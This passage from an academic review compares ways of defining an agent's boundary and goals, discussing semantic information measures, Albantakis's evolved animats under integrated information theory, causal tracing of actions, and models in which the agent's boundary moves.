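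Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a second measure that avoids this result. *Observed* semantic information counts only the information that a system acquires from its surroundings over time and uses to survive. A bacterium that keeps sensing the direction of food has some of this information, but the lumps have none, because their surroundings provide no information beyond what their material already provides. The analyst sums $nC$, the non-closure of Krakauer and colleagues, over time and keeps only the part that viability depends on. Krakauer and colleagues' 2014 preprint treats a high $nC$ as a sign of a badly drawn boundary, whereas here some $nC$ is necessary for agency.

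Information that helps an agent survive can also flow from the agent to its surroundings. For example, an artificial pancreas measures a person's blood sugar and releases insulin, so the person's survival depends on what the device observes. Neither of the two measures counts this information, although Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a similar measure could. If the analyst moves the device inside the boundary, the flow becomes internal, and the analyst would need yet another measure to count it.

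The 2018 paper leaves the search over boundaries to future work. In their 2022 survey, Baltieri and colleagues call it a conjecture that agents generally have high levels of both kinds of semantic information. A full search would take a lot of computation, because the analyst would have to repeat the calculation for every boundary, timescale and starting distribution. There are 52 ways to group five food locations and 115,975 ways to group ten.

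### Two animats that do the same job

Kolchinsky and Wolpert determine a system's boundary from how it uses information. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, reverses this order by first using integrated information to find out whether a unified system exists, and only then asking what it would take for that system to have goals.

Her animats are simulated creatures that move left or right along the bottom of a small grid while blocks fall and drift sideways. An animat has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain has up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden units, each either on or off. A sensor turns on whenever a block is directly above it, at any height, so an animat must combine several readings to work out a block's size and direction.

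Albantakis started 50 separate populations of animats whose brain units were unconnected. The animats that caught and avoided the most blocks had the most offspring, whose genes then mutated at random. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 populations had produced animats that never made a mistake. In six of those 13, some signals returned to units they had already passed through.

She compares two of these perfect animats. In one, signals travel only forwards, from the sensors through the hidden units to the motors. In the other, two hidden units also influence each other. Using the 2014 version of integrated information theory, which measures integration by $\Phi$, she finds that these two units form a maximum of $\Phi$ and so have their own causal boundary. The feedforward brain has a $\Phi$ of zero. Albantakis describes it as a cascade of switches in which any boundary would be arbitrary.

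Integration wasn't needed for this task, but it may help with harder ones. When the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, which takes more memory, they evolved more integrated brains. In principle, a feedforward network can do any task if it has enough units and time steps. Albantakis argues that integrated networks need fewer units and connections and adapt more easily, so they tend to evolve when resources are limited and the environment is complex.

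### Actions caused from within

If a system has a boundary of its own, the next step is to find out whether its actions start inside that boundary. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, traced each movement of their animats back to the units whose states one step earlier had caused it. They then traced the causes of those causes, for up to 15 steps or until only sensors remained. The same animat could make the same movement twice from different causes, with one sensor contributing the first time and the other sensor the second time.

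The animats evolved under three conditions. The baseline group did the task with sizes 1 and 3. The second group did the same task with only one sensor. The third had two sensors but had to catch sizes 1 and 4 and avoid sizes 2 and 3. In both harder conditions, the causal chains inside the animats were stronger and lasted longer than in the baseline. Hidden units caused a larger share of actions only in the one-sensor animats, probably because they had to use memory to make up for the missing sensor. That result comes from the 11 of 50 one-sensor populations that reached at least 80 per cent success.

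The answer depends on how far back an analyst looks, as it did for the agents that had to remember what a symbol meant. Juel and colleagues also took each animat's set of units as given. They acknowledge that analysts can't always draw the boundary in advance, and suggest defining an agent as a system that defines and maintains its own stable causal borders and can act in ways that originate within them.

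The size of the units also matters. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, built an animat from 72 simple logic gates. All but the two sensors fall into five groups of 10 to 17 gates, and each group behaves like a single unit that updates once for every four updates of its gates. Three of the groups, with 43 gates in total, form an integrated core. The core's $\Phi$ is only 0.032 when measured over gates, because cutting one connection affects just two gates. Its $\Phi$ is higher when measured over groups, because the same cut has a larger effect.

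The larger scale also gives a different explanation of the animat's behaviour. To move left, the animat has to turn one motor on and keep the other off. At the level of gates, each motor's state has its own cause, but nothing causes the combination. The combination does have a cause at the level of groups, which involves one sensor and two of the three core groups.

The sensor and the motors lie outside the core because signals pass between them and the core in only one direction. On this account, the animat's movement and part of its cause lie in the animat's surroundings. The core's boundary is also provisional, because the network was too large for an exhaustive search and a smaller set of gates or an intermediate grouping might have a higher $\Phi$.

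### Which comes first, the boundary or the goal?

Suppose a feedforward animat and an integrated one make the same movements in every situation. This is a stronger assumption than equal fitness, since the perfect animats in Albantakis's experiment used various strategies, but integrated information theory allows systems with different integration to behave identically. MEG depends only on how a system chooses and what its choices cause. If the motors are the decision variables and the target is whether the animat handles each block correctly, both animats get the same score. The integration rule finds a system only in the integrated animat. There it selects hidden units, which MEG doesn't mention, and excludes the motors, which MEG starts from.

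Albantakis accepts that "it tries to catch small blocks" completely describes a perfect animat's behaviour, but she objects that this goal comes from the experimenter, who chose which animats would reproduce. For a goal to matter to the animat, the animat has to be a single system, and something in its own causal structure has to correspond to the goal. If the feedforward animat is only a row of switches, there is no single system to have the goal. People see intention in it because of how their own brains respond to its movements.

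She makes the same objection to measuring what an animat's brain represents. In a similar task, animats with ten hidden units had only about 0.6 bits of information about features such as a block's size and direction, beyond what their sensors showed at that moment. More importantly, an investigator has to decide which features count, and the information may be meaningful to the investigator without affecting what the animat does.

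Someone who follows Dennett, as MacDermott and colleagues do, can reply that we attribute goals in order to predict behaviour. The feedforward animat will avoid the next large block just as reliably as the integrated one, and assuming that it wants to avoid blocks would be just as useful to a person designing blocks to get past it. Discovering that its $\Phi$ is zero would change none of those predictions. Albantakis agrees that integration doesn't guarantee goals either. The integrated pair of hidden units supports at most three distinctions, and she thinks such animats are still a long way from having goals of their own.

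Her comparison can't settle the dispute, because the feedforward brain has zero integrated information as a result of its wiring, and both sides already agree about the wiring and the behaviour. They disagree about whether a goal has to belong to something that exists as one thing for itself. The claim that it does depends on the wider case for integrated information theory, and anyone who rejects the theory has little reason to deny that the feedforward animat has goals.

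The integration rule does have the practical advantage of separating two unrelated mice that MEG would merge. An analyst could use it to draw the boundaries and then use MEG to look for goals inside them. But this combination would miss every feedforward system, however purposeful its behaviour. It would probably also miss a goal-directed program on an ordinary computer, if computers split into many small complexes as defenders of the theory expect. These are serious omissions for someone who wants to know what will act on the world.

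### Agents with a moving boundary

Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, object to fixing the boundary before asking what the agent does. They start from an earlier definition of an agent as a system that is distinct from its environment, actively regulates its interaction with that environment, and does so according to its own goals or norms. They think it is wrong to treat the first condition as a separate step, because an agent's boundary may change as it interacts. For example, a person using a tool may temporarily form one system with it. They propose that an agent is a system that can extend and contract its own causal boundary.

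The model has a sensor, a motor and one unit for the environment, each in state +1 or −1. The environment affects the sensor, the sensor affects the motor, and the motor affects both the environment and the sensor. By the 2014 definition, the only candidates with a positive $\Phi$ are the sensor and motor together and the set of all three units.

When the extra connection is strong, the sensor and motor score higher, because they mostly respond to each other and are nearly blind to the environment. When it is weak, all three units score higher. At a strength of around 1.1, the winner depends on the current state, so the boundary moves back and forth as the state changes. Aguilera and colleagues measure this movement by

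$$\langle|\Delta\Phi|\rangle-|\langle\Delta\Phi\rangle|$$

where $\Delta\Phi$ is the first candidate's $\Phi$ minus the second's, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. If the difference is always 0.1, the measure is $0.1-0.1=0$. If it is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, the measure is $0.1-0=0.1$.

Aguilera and colleagues then evolved agents of this kind to stay in whichever of two squares was lit, while the light switched between them at random. Most of the 20 best agents scored zero at most strengths of the connection to the environment, except at a strength of around 1, where most had a positive score. They speculate that the task is possible but difficult at that strength, so an agent has to combine its noisy input with its internal state.

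This proposal treats a near-tie between two candidates as the mark of an agent, although a near-tie otherwise looks like a defect in a maximizing rule. However, the proposal separates agency from success even more sharply than the animats do, since many of the best light-seekers would not be agents. The measure also does not capture goals, and it compares only two candidates, which the researchers had already labelled as the agent and the agent with its environment.

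A larger gap is that the measure doesn't test what moves the boundary. If random changes in the environment unit kept switching the winner, the score would be positive even though the agent controlled nothing. Baltieri and colleagues describe an experiment by Masumori and colleagues that is closer to what the definition requires. Masumori's group connected living rat neurons to a simple robot and gave the neurons a task. Networks that learned the task reduced the incoming stimulation by controlling the robot. Networks that couldn't learn it cut off the neurons bringing the stimulation in, which left those neurons outside the boundary.
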